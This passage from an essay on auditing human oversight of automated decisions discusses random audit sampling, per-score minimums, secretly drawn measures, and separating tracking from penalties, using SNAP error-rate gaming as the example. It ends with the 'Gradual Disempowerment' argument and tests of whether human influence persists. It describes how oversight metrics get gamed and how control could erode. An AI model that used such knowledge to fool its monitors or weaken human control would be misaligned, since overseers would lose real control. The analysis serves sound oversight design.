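Outside auditors should draw the sample themselves, from everything the software produced. If an office picks 50 files for the auditor, it can spend a week preparing them, but if the auditor picks 50 out of 10,000 the day before a visit, the office would have to prepare all 10,000 in advance. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of both the software's performance and how far reviewers depend on it. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate the people who supervise, so that they don't grow too close to the institution. Pay matters too. For example, the consultant who helped Wisconsin reduce its SNAP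 errors took a share of the state's bonus.

Using several indicators helps only if an office can't make up for a low score on one with high scores on the others. Suppose a regulator averages three scores and sets the pass mark at 80%. An office with a review rate of 98%, complete paperwork in 99% of files and a catch rate of 43% would pass. Setting a separate minimum for each score would prevent the average from hiding the low catch rate.

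A regulator can also withhold some details. Suppose it publishes six possible measures and draws two at random after the year ends. There are 15 possible pairs, so an office that has worked on only two measures has one chance in 15 of being judged on exactly those. The same idea applies to individual cases. Airport screeners know that their machines will show them planted threats, but they don't know when, and the EDPS suggests showing simulated anomalies to people who oversee automated decisions.

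Keeping measures secret can be unfair, because an office should know what the law requires before anyone punishes it. Publishing the full list of measures largely solves this problem, because they all test the same known duty to judge the case. Only the auditor's choice of measures and files then stays secret. But if the regulator kept the whole list secret, it could choose whichever measure made an office it disliked look bad.

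The measure used to track performance should also be separate from the one used to set bonuses or penalties. USDA used a single SNAP error rate for both, so when states distorted it to earn bonuses, USDA could no longer tell how the program as a whole was doing. Reviewers from outside the states could have checked a separate sample of 1,000 households, with no money at stake, and estimated the share with a wrong payment to within about two percentage points. A large gap between that estimate and the official one would have been a sign that the official one was distorted.

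Keeping tracking separate from penalties is hard. If the tracking sample shows that an office misses most of its errors, the regulator will be under pressure to act, and reviewers who expect this will treat the sample as another test. A law could forbid the regulator from using tracking results to set penalties. The regulator could also collect the results without naming offices, though it then couldn't help the worst ones. An anonymous national sample looks like the best compromise, with penalties based on separate audits and on falsified records.

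### Counting reviews across a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) want to measure human influence on a much larger scale, across the economy, culture and government, so that a decline doesn't go unnoticed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose control of all three without any sudden takeover. Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, voters and taxpayers, and may serve them less well once AI can do most of the work.

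The share of a society's automated decisions that people review could stay high while people's influence over those decisions fell, so it would be a poor measure of influence, even though many organisations already keep the records. Suppose software in a country makes 100 million important decisions a year, and people review 90 million of them and change five million. Ten years later, it makes a billion decisions, and people review 900 million and change one million. The review rate is 90% in both years. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the time spent on each review falls from ten minutes to one.

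The share of decisions that people change fell from 5% to 0.1%, which is more informative but still ambiguous. The software may have improved, or reviewers' own judgments may have moved closer to its recommendations. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and others gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score, and writes that people don't notice this effect. A reviewer who sincerely agrees with the software's recommendation would count as a person exercising influence, even if the software had shaped the reviewer's reasons.

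People can also have a great deal of influence over automated decisions when the review rate is low. If they set an agent's limits carefully, change them when they want to and can switch it off, they may control it well without reviewing individual decisions. In Poland, the ministry officials who adjusted the profiling formula probably had more influence than the caseworkers, but a national count of reviews would have measured only the caseworkers' involvement.

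A more direct test is whether institutions respond when people change their minds. Suppose a parliament raises the income limit for a benefit, so that 50,000 more households qualify. If 48,000 of them receive it within three months, the system is following human instructions, whether or not anyone reviews the claims. If only 5,000 do, either lawmakers have lost some influence or the office is slow. Comparing the result with earlier reforms could help show which. Researchers could ask similar questions about court orders, successful appeals and attempts to withdraw a system.

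This would test the influence of lawmakers and judges more than that of claimants, and it assumes that lawmakers and judges form their own wishes. If members of parliament take their arguments and draft laws from AI systems, institutions could follow every instruction while people had less and less influence over the content of those instructions.
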